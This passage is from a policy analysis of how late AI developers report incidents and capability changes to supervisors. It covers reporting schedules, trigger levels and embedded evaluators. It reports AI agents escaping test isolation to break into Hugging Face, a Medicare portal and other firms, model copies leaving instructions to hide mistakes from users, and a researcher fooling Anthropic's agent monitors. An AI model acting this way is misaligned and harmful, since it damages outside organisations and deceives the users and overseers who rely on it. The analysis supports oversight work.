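Only the rule on deception covers near misses, and it is also narrow. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that many copies of the model had left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from the user, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). A supervisor would probably want to know this. But hiding a mistake from a user is different from deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and OpenAI could also argue that the behavior did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.

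### The dates

The table covers five cases from 2026. The OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia. That row uses Australian dates.

| Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the affected party or a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
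| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies, May | Late July | Google says it told the companies and federal authorities; dates unknown | 18 September |
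| OpenAI paused internal use of a long-horizon model, date unknown | Unknown | None known | 20 July |

Two delays pass before the developer tells anyone outside about an incident. The discovery delay runs from the incident until the developer notices it, and the notification delay runs from then until the developer tells the affected party or an authority. The next table gives both in days for the four breaches. The discovery delay for the Hugging Face intrusion runs from its first day, "late July" means 21 to 31 July, and a date known only as April or May could be any day of that month.

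| Breach | Discovery delay | Notification delay | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 97 |
| Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 5 by Hugging Face; 10 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Unknown | Unknown | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Gemini's three companies | 51 to 91 | Unknown | 110 to 140 |

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the Medicare access when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. By 12 August, its security team had documented what the agent had done in June. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Staff may have found the access some days before they documented it, in which case the discovery delay was shorter than 54 days and the notification delay longer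 than 29.

A strict deadline would have shortened only the notification delay. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, when the incident was already 57 days old.

OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, 92 days after the access and nine days after OpenAI's email. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body with the most relevant expertise, heard the same day, after the agency had dealt with the immediate problem. Services Australia had rated the incident as low impact, and one of its security managers said the agency had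 first focused on checking and fixing the problem.

OpenAI's email was inaccurate despite the extra weeks before it was sent. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* quotes a later OpenAI statement that the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). This seems right, because Services Australia needed to know which portal to check and could have started checking in August.

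OpenAI was not solely responsible for the 14 days between its email and public disclosure. A Services Australia manager wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. An authority may have its own reasons for keeping an incident quiet, so the date of public disclosure is a poor guide to how promptly a developer told the government.

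### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered the July intrusion before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

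OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. When it contacted Hugging Face about its findings the next day, it realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably involved, and informed the public on 21 July. That was quick, but OpenAI had received earlier warnings.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three early signals. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. After another alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised internal system offline, and they told the maker of the affected software the next day. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes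 that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The discovery delay was eight days if discovery means finding evidence of this particular intrusion. But OpenAI had known for weeks that its agents were behaving in unauthorised ways. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so it's unclear how much a developer must understand before the 15-day reporting period starts. If the alert of 27 June had counted as the discovery of a reportable incident, OpenAI's deadline would have been 12 July, during the intrusion. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began.

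Outsiders have checked only part of this timeline. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the earlier warnings and OpenAI's discovery on 19 July. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but its own account is still the main source for when its staff first understood the problem.

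### Breaches during outside tests

Google learned about Gemini's breaches from Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models' cyber abilities. Irregular ran the exercise in May and alerted Google in late July, after the news about Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. It is unclear when Irregular noticed the breaches. On a plain reading of SB 53, the developer's 15-day reporting period would not start while only its contractor knew.

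Google then kept the matter from the public for about seven or eight weeks. It confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google argued that it had no need to disclose them because the model did no damage and stopped each time it recognised a real company's system. This is a reasonable argument about how serious the breaches were, but Google made that assessment itself. Google told federal authorities at some point. If it did so in July, officials knew long before the public did.

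Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) also links this disclosure, and a similar one by Meta, to Irregular's tests. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, so Anthropic may have gone public within days of learning about the breaches, or it may have known earlier. Without the date of discovery, it is unclear whether nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the breaches or Anthropic waited to tell others. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident.

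OpenAI's review of old runs and Irregular's warning to Google both followed the Hugging Face incident. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the Medicare and Gemini breaches might have stayed hidden much longer. These discovery delays therefore depended partly on luck and do not show how long a routine check takes.

### Testing, training and internal deployment

All four breaches happened during testing or training. OpenAI (2026) described the Hugging Face intrusion as the result of an internal evaluation. According to CyberScoop, the main model involved was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the access to Australian government websites happened during "internal training and evaluation". Anthropic's and Google's models were also being tested.

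SB 53's quarterly summaries cover risk from "internal use", but the law doesn't define the term, so a developer could argue that a training run is not use and leave it out. The developer would still have to report a critical safety incident during training, because that duty covers incidents involving its frontier models at any stage.

The long-horizon model is the clearest case of internal deployment. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed the model's failures and the pause in staff access, but it had already restored access by then. Outsiders therefore had no chance to question whether the new safeguards were good enough before staff started using the model again. The information lag is unknown because the dates of the failures and the pause are unknown.

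OpenAI left these new safeguards off during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Safeguards for models at work inside a company may therefore do little about incidents during testing, which made up most known cases in 2026.

### Which cases the law covered

SB 53 was in force throughout, but it probably did not require reports on most of these cases. None of the four breaches is known to have injured anyone or caused close to a billion dollars in damage, so only the law's rule on deception could apply. The Medicare and Gemini breaches affected outside organisations, and neither is known to have involved a model deceiving its own developer. The same seems true of Anthropic's cases.

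The Hugging Face incident has the strongest case for being reportable under the law. OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them, in a test designed to measure hacking skill rather than deception of OpenAI. Cal OES would still have to decide whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" and whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If so, OpenAI had until 3 August to report it, counting from 19 July. The law covered the long-horizon model's failures only if they included deceiving OpenAI in this way.

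The EU Code offers a clearer basis for reporting the Hugging Face incident because it expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory that learned of its model's involvement on 20 July would have had until 25 July to report. OpenAI could not have relied on the argument that the AI Act excludes internal models, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not internal-only. However, the Commission could not yet enforce these rules in July. RAISE was not in force for any of the five cases. It would probably leave similar doubts about which incidents count, because New York has brought it closer to SB 53.

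A developer may also have reported one of these incidents to Cal OES without the public hearing of it, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary, but it will contain only anonymised and combined information.

Where no law applies, the timing depends on company policy. On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of worrying model behaviour and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* dates the oldest case to the previous October, so the public learned of it about 11 months later. OpenAI now aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases involving third parties can take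 longer, even though these are the ones that people outside the company most need to know about. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it remains "internal and voluntary".

### What a handful of cases cannot show

These cases are too few and too closely connected to give a typical delay. Several share a testing company, and most came to light after the same incident. They also can't show which developer reports fastest, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more old incidents, and so report longer delays, than one that doesn't. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so its reported delays may get longer.

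Incidents with long delays are also more likely to be missing. If a model broke into a company on 1 September and the news took as long to come out as it did for Gemini, the public would hear about it between 20 December and 19 January. A list drawn up in November would leave it out but include any September incident that the developer disclosed within a week. The known cases show that delays of three months or more happen, but the proportion of all incidents that take that long could be much higher or lower.

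## How much warning time the lag takes away

The reporting schedule causes part of the information lag. The size of that part depends on the reporting interval, T, and the filing delay, d.

### The delay built into a schedule

Suppose an indicator crosses its trigger on a random day. The wait until the next report date can be anything from 0 to T days, so it averages T/2. The supervisor then waits another d days for the filing:

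average delay = T/2 + d

longest delay = T + d

For a Call Report, with a reporting interval (T) of 91 days and a filing delay (d) of 30 days, the average wait is 75.5 days and the longest is 121. Shortening the filing delay by a day shortens every wait by a day, while shortening the interval by a day shortens the longest wait by a day but the average by only half a day.

These formulas assume that the firm notices the crossing at once, but an AI developer has to run a test to detect it. If the developer tests every m days, and the test dates are unrelated to the report dates, the average delay grows by m/2 and the longest delay by m. A developer that tested every six months and reported every quarter would inform its supervisor an average of 166.5 days after the crossing, and 303 days at worst.

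### How much an indicator grows in the meantime

If a bank's capital ratio falls by a steady 0.3 percentage points a quarter, it falls by 0.4 points in 121 days. Several measures of AI ability have grown exponentially instead, which means that they double in a roughly constant time, D. Over a lag of x days, such an indicator grows by a factor of

2^(x/D)

The best-known doubling times describe the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For the best models released between 2019 and early 2025, this horizon doubled every 207 days (95 percent confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

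Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks, which put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR corrected an error in its measurements that March, so the January figures may be slightly off. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed METR's data on the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months (about 122 days) with Claude Mythos Preview included.

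| Doubling time | Source | Growth over 14 days | Growth over 75.5 days | Growth over 121 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 1.05 times | 1.29 times | 1.50 times |
| 122 days | AISI, May 2026 | 1.08 times | 1.54 times | 1.99 times |
| 89 days | METR, January 2026 | 1.12 times | 1.80 times | 2.57 times |

At the 122-day rate, an indicator that crosses its trigger just after a quarterly report date will have doubled by the time the supervisor hears about it.

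Task length does not measure danger, which can also depend on what a model has access to and what advice it gives. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have answers that a computer can check.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Progress has been less impressive where success is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

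Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models do in real research. Using figures from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant gap would not change the table, because the growth factor depends only on the doubling time. But Naam also finds that task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If he is right, the doubling time is longer, and task lengths grow less before each late report arrives.

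A supervisor would need the doubling time of whatever indicator its trigger uses, and some indicators don't have one. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate doubled in about seven months, but it can double only once more because it can't exceed 100 percent.

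### What a snapshot misses

Some reports are snapshots, which describe a firm on a single day, as a bank's balance sheet does. A snapshot can miss anything that begins and ends between two report dates. If a state lasts s days, and s is less than T, a snapshot shows it only if it began in the last s days before a report date. It could have begun on any of T days, so

chance that a snapshot shows the state = s/T

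A model that stays internal-only for 42 days has a 46 percent chance (42/91) of appearing in a quarterly snapshot of unreleased models. If staff started using it on 5 January and the company released it on 16 February, it would not appear. The chance is 23 percent for a three-week period and about 3 percent for a three-day event, such as the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

A report that covers the whole period doesn't have this gap. A bank's income statement includes a loss from any day in the period. An AI developer could similarly list every model that staff used during the quarter, with dates, and that list would always include the 42-day model.

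However, the list would usually arrive too late to be useful before release. With a 30-day filing delay, it would reach the supervisor during the 42 days only if staff had begun using the model in the last 12 days of the quarter. The chance of that is 12/91, or 13 percent.

### Mythos Preview under four schedules

The table uses the dates of Mythos Preview, taken from Anthropic's own publications, to illustrate how much the choice of reporting schedule matters. It does not show what any law required. It counts from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic opened an early version to its staff. The last column shows how much an indicator that doubles every 122 days would have grown before the supervisor heard of the model.

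| Schedule | Supervisor learns of the model | Day | Time left before the announcement | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access for an outside evaluator | 24 February | 0 | 42 days | None |
| Report within 14 days of internal deployment, as Delaney and colleagues propose for major changes in risk | 10 March | 14 | 28 days | 1.08 times |
| Public announcement | 7 April | 42 | None | 1.27 times |
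| Bank-style quarterly report for 31 March | 30 April | 65 | None; 23 days late | 1.45 times |

The quarterly report comes last even though Anthropic opened the model only 35 days before the end of a quarter, which shortened the wait for it. If Anthropic had opened the model on 1 April, a quarterly report would have arrived on 30 July, day 120, while the 14-day report would still have arrived on day 14.

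The day 0 figure for standing access assumes that the evaluator hears of the model when the staff do, but finding out what the model can do takes longer. METR says its time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks each, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, day 73, with a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

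### Setting the trigger lower

A supervisor that can't shorten the lag can compensate by choosing a lower trigger. If the trigger is half the hazard level (the level at which serious harm becomes likely) and the indicator doubles every 122 days, the lead time is 122 days. A report that arrives 121 days after the indicator reaches the trigger leaves one day to act.

To leave enough time, the indicator has to take at least as long to reach the hazard level as the information lag and the action lag together. The highest trigger that allows this is

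trigger = hazard level × 2^(−(information lag + action lag)/D)

Suppose the supervisor needs 60 days to act and the doubling time is 122 days. With a 121-day information lag, the trigger has to be 2^(−181/122), or about 36 percent, of the hazard level. With a 14-day lag, it can be 66 percent.

| Doubling time | Trigger with a 14-day lag | Trigger with a 121-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 78% of the hazard level | 55% |
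| 122 days | 66% | 36% |
| 89 days | 56% | 24% |

Suppose officials decided that a model able to complete 20-hour tasks (an invented figure) was too dangerous to run without stronger security. To get 60 days' warning with the 121-day lag and the 122-day doubling time, they would have to set the trigger at 7.2 hours. By the time they heard that a model had crossed it, the horizon would be about 14.2 hours. With the 14-day lag, they could set the trigger at 13.1 hours and get the same warning.

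### Jumps in ability

These formulas assume smooth growth, but abilities can jump when a developer finishes a new model. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubled about 2.86 times, from about 12 hours to 87, in the two months between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. At a steady doubling time of 122 days, two months would bring only half a doubling.

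The estimate is indirect because the post converts a general capability score into task length. Still, a jump of that size multiplies the indicator by 7.3. If one model were at 14 percent of the hazard level, its successor would reach it, and a trigger set at 36 percent would give no lead time.

Capabilities can jump without a new model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on small company networks. The later version was the first model to complete both ranges. A supervisor that required reports only on new models might never have heard about the improvement.

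### Noisy measurements

Measurement error can matter more than the reporting lag. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of growth at the 122-day rate. Nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed a trigger at 7.2 hours, or even the hazard level at 20.

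Long tasks are the main difficulty in measuring what a model can do. METR's January set had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. METR relied on estimates for the rest. AISI's set had only six tasks of that length, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell from them where the model's ability ended.

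Changing the test can also push a model's estimate past a trigger. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A supervisor with a trigger at 180 minutes would have had to act on an unchanged model that OpenAI had released more than five months earlier.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the estimates together. A supervisor's trigger may therefore be safer if it compares a new model with the last one assessed, using the same tasks for both.

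### A doubling time that shortens unseen

Officials have to choose a doubling time to set a trigger, and that doubling time may be out of date by the time they use it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat that trend. With a 121-day information lag and 60 days to act, officials would have set the trigger at 60 percent of the hazard level using the November estimate and at 42 percent using the February estimate.

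Specialists have underestimated AI progress too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post from March 2026, a METR researcher describes forecasts made a month earlier as already much too conservative. The earlier trend had pointed to a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year.

Internal deployment makes a faster trend harder to see, because public charts leave out unreleased models. Kwa and colleagues date each model by its public announcement, so their chart lags behind internal progress but still shows the right doubling time if every model stays internal for the same period. If that period is getting longer, the chart makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose ability doubles every 122 days inside a company, and two models are three doublings, or 366 days, apart. If the company announces the earlier model after 30 days and the later one after 90,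 the announcements are 426 days apart, and outsiders will calculate a doubling time of 142 days.

METR found signs of a hidden acceleration at Anthropic, where it examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone looking only at public models could have seen one jump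 at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the true acceleration figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't determine the true figure because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

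With an acceleration of this size, a trigger based on the old rate would leave too little time to respond. Suppose the supervisor assumes that the indicator doubles every 122 days, but it is growing 1.9 times as fast and doubles every 64 days. With the 121-day lag, the supervisor sets the trigger at 36 percent of the hazard level. The indicator reaches the hazard level 95 days after crossing the trigger, 26 days before the report arrives. With the 14-day lag and a trigger at 66 percent, the indicator reaches the hazard level on day 39, 25 days after the report arrives. That is too soon for the supervisor to complete its planned 60-day response, but it can still take emergency measures.

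### False alarms from lower triggers

Officials could allow for jumps, noise and faster growth by setting the trigger even lower, but this would produce more false alarms. If a test overestimated a model's true horizon of 5 hours by half, the result of 7.5 hours would set off the trigger at 7.2 hours but not the one at 13.1. Other models would have true horizons above the lower trigger but never come near 20 hours, because their developers had stopped improving them.

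Bank supervisors face the same trade-off. In Correia and colleagues' data, catching a few more failing banks meant wrongly flagging about five times as many others. False alarms use up officials' time and may make them slower to respond to the next warning, which would lengthen the action lag. They do less damage if crossing the lower trigger leads only to a new test, and any restrictions on the model come after the result.

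## Ways to shorten the lag and what they cost

A supervisor that lowers its trigger to allow for late information will get more false alarms. It can avoid the extra false alarms if the information arrives sooner. Some proposals would make developers report earlier, while others would let outsiders see changes for themselves.

### Reports when something changes

An event-triggered report removes the wait for the next report date. Delaney and colleagues propose three questions for deciding when a developer should report to its regulator on internal use:

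1. Is the system in scope? It is if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released. It might be more capable or have fewer safeguards, or the developer might have trained it in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
2. Has the previous safety case failed? A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It needs updating if the model has gained means, motive or opportunity to do harm, or after a serious incident that nobody foresaw. The developer then has 14 days to send a full update, or a shorter one if only part of the argument has failed. A system with no safety case needs a full report.
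3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer reports anyway, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

Suppose a developer gives its staff access on 1 March to a model more capable than anything the company sells. No safety case exists, so a full report is due by 15 March. On 10 April engineers let the model change training code without review, which gives it more opportunity to do harm. A shorter update is due by 24 April. If nothing else important changes, the next report is due on 24 July and can largely repeat the last one.

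Supervisors wait at most 14 days to learn that the company has opened a model or widened its access, because the company knows the date of the change. They may wait longer to learn of a new ability, because someone has to test for it first. With tests every three months, the average wait would be about 60 days, so faster reporting needs to be paired with more frequent testing.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for scores on a few public tests of software engineering and AI research. Developers would report the scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. This schedule is meant to limit the work, because the tests are expensive and hard to run reliably. They also warn that the best models may be close to the maximum score on these tests, which would make the scores a poor measure of further improvement. A supervisor could set the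 same schedule for other disclosures, such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to training code a human expert reviews.

Both proposals leave the developer to judge whether a change is big enough to report. A company that wanted to avoid attention could call every update minor and wait for the quarterly report. The three-month limit restricts the delay, but 90 days is more than twice as long as the 42 days Claude Mythos Preview spent in internal use only. Requiring a report after events that take little judgment to identify would be safer. These could include opening a new model to staff, removing a safeguard or giving a model access to training systems. The last of these would also cover a case that Delaney and colleagues' first question may miss. A model with the same abilities as a public product doesn't clearly match any of their examples of a riskier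 system, even if staff have connected it to the company's training code.

Short deadlines can also lead to rushed work, which was Anthropic's reason for lengthening its testing interval in 2024. Delaney and colleagues would let developers reuse recent test results and write less when less has changed. They also ask developers to explain what they have left out and to give the best arguments against their own conclusions. Because telling the supervisor that a major new model exists requires no testing, a developer could send a one-page notice on the first day and the analysis two weeks later.

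### Periodic assessment of a whole company

Outsiders can also regularly assess everything a company is using, whether or not it is about to release a model. METR took this approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

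METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on which confidential details could be made public. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the joint report on 19 May. A change made on the last day of the assessment was 64 days old at publication, and one made on the first day was 92. The average is 78 days, close to the 75.5 days for a Call Report. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 42 days before the joint report was published.

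The wait is much longer for anything that changed after 16 March. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) said in May that a second round would begin within a few months. METR's *Featured Research* lists its risk assessments by date and showed no second joint report by late September. If the next assessment period began on 1 December and METR took as long as before, it would publish on 3 March 2027. A model that staff had started using on 17 March 2026 would then have gone 351 days without appearing in one of these reports.

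METR completed narrower work in the meantime. It published its findings on acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November, a week after it finished examining the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public, and any supervisor relying on the public review, learned of that doubt 113 days after 15 July.

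The pilot's terms also limited what METR could reveal. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others joined and left. Companies could redact or anonymise confidential facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this in the report only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support or that mattered little to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

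METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. The generous terms probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, and none of them had a right to approve the final report. Those terms were reasonable for a first attempt, but a supervisor could not rely on them for long. Unlike banks, which can't withdraw from an examination, the companies could leave, and the one with the worst results would have the strongest reason to do so.

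Companies can also redact evidence after an assessment, as Anthropic did with METR's study of its acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a supervisor that must keep them confidential.

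### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator with standing access can start work without waiting for an assessment period. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR reports that he disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, although they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and planning. 80,000 Hours reports that he also found overly broad permissions and unmonitored computing jobs. A company might have described the same monitors as effective in a written summary.

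Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six-person team has office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

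OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with its own subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length of the two organisations' projects. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from OpenAI and Apollo.

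| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Size or length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | A narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
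| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later its monitoring | Two assessments planned | Public reporting planned |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks | Public findings planned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

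Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but that arrangement was still at an early stage in October.

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to standing access. At OpenAI, the Apollo and Transluce projects have end dates and fixed subjects, so evaluators might not see a new model that falls outside their subject or appears after they leave. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

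OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right that it falls short, since an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would have unusually poor access. The programme could still reveal a great deal about the training runs and tests it covers.

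### Whom an evaluator may tell

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the arrangement with the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. METR's access is similar, but bank inspectors work for the supervisor, so the supervisor knows about a problem as soon as an inspector finds it. If METR finds a problem at Anthropic, Anthropic may know that day, while California may have to wait for the published report.

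The companies and evaluators have mainly negotiated over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. METR can now publish its findings about Anthropic without permission and publicly question any redactions. Reuters' account of these terms doesn't mention a right to share findings with a regulator in confidence.

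Without that right, an evaluator learns of problems sooner but may do little to shorten the supervisor's lag. If Apollo found a serious problem in the first week of its four months at OpenAI and published only at the end, the supervisor would wait nearly four months to learn of it, about as long as the longest wait for a Call Report. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also delays the supervisor if the supervisor learns of problems only when they are published.

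Information from employees could take longer still. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but perhaps not what it was.

A contract or a law could let evaluators report urgent findings to a named authority at any time. OpenAI could still have its repair period before publication, and the supervisor could check that it made the repairs. Employees might speak less freely if they expected evaluators to pass their words to the government. Limiting the rule to specified dangers, such as a model escaping its controls, would reduce that problem and still cover the most urgent cases.

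### Audits and government testing

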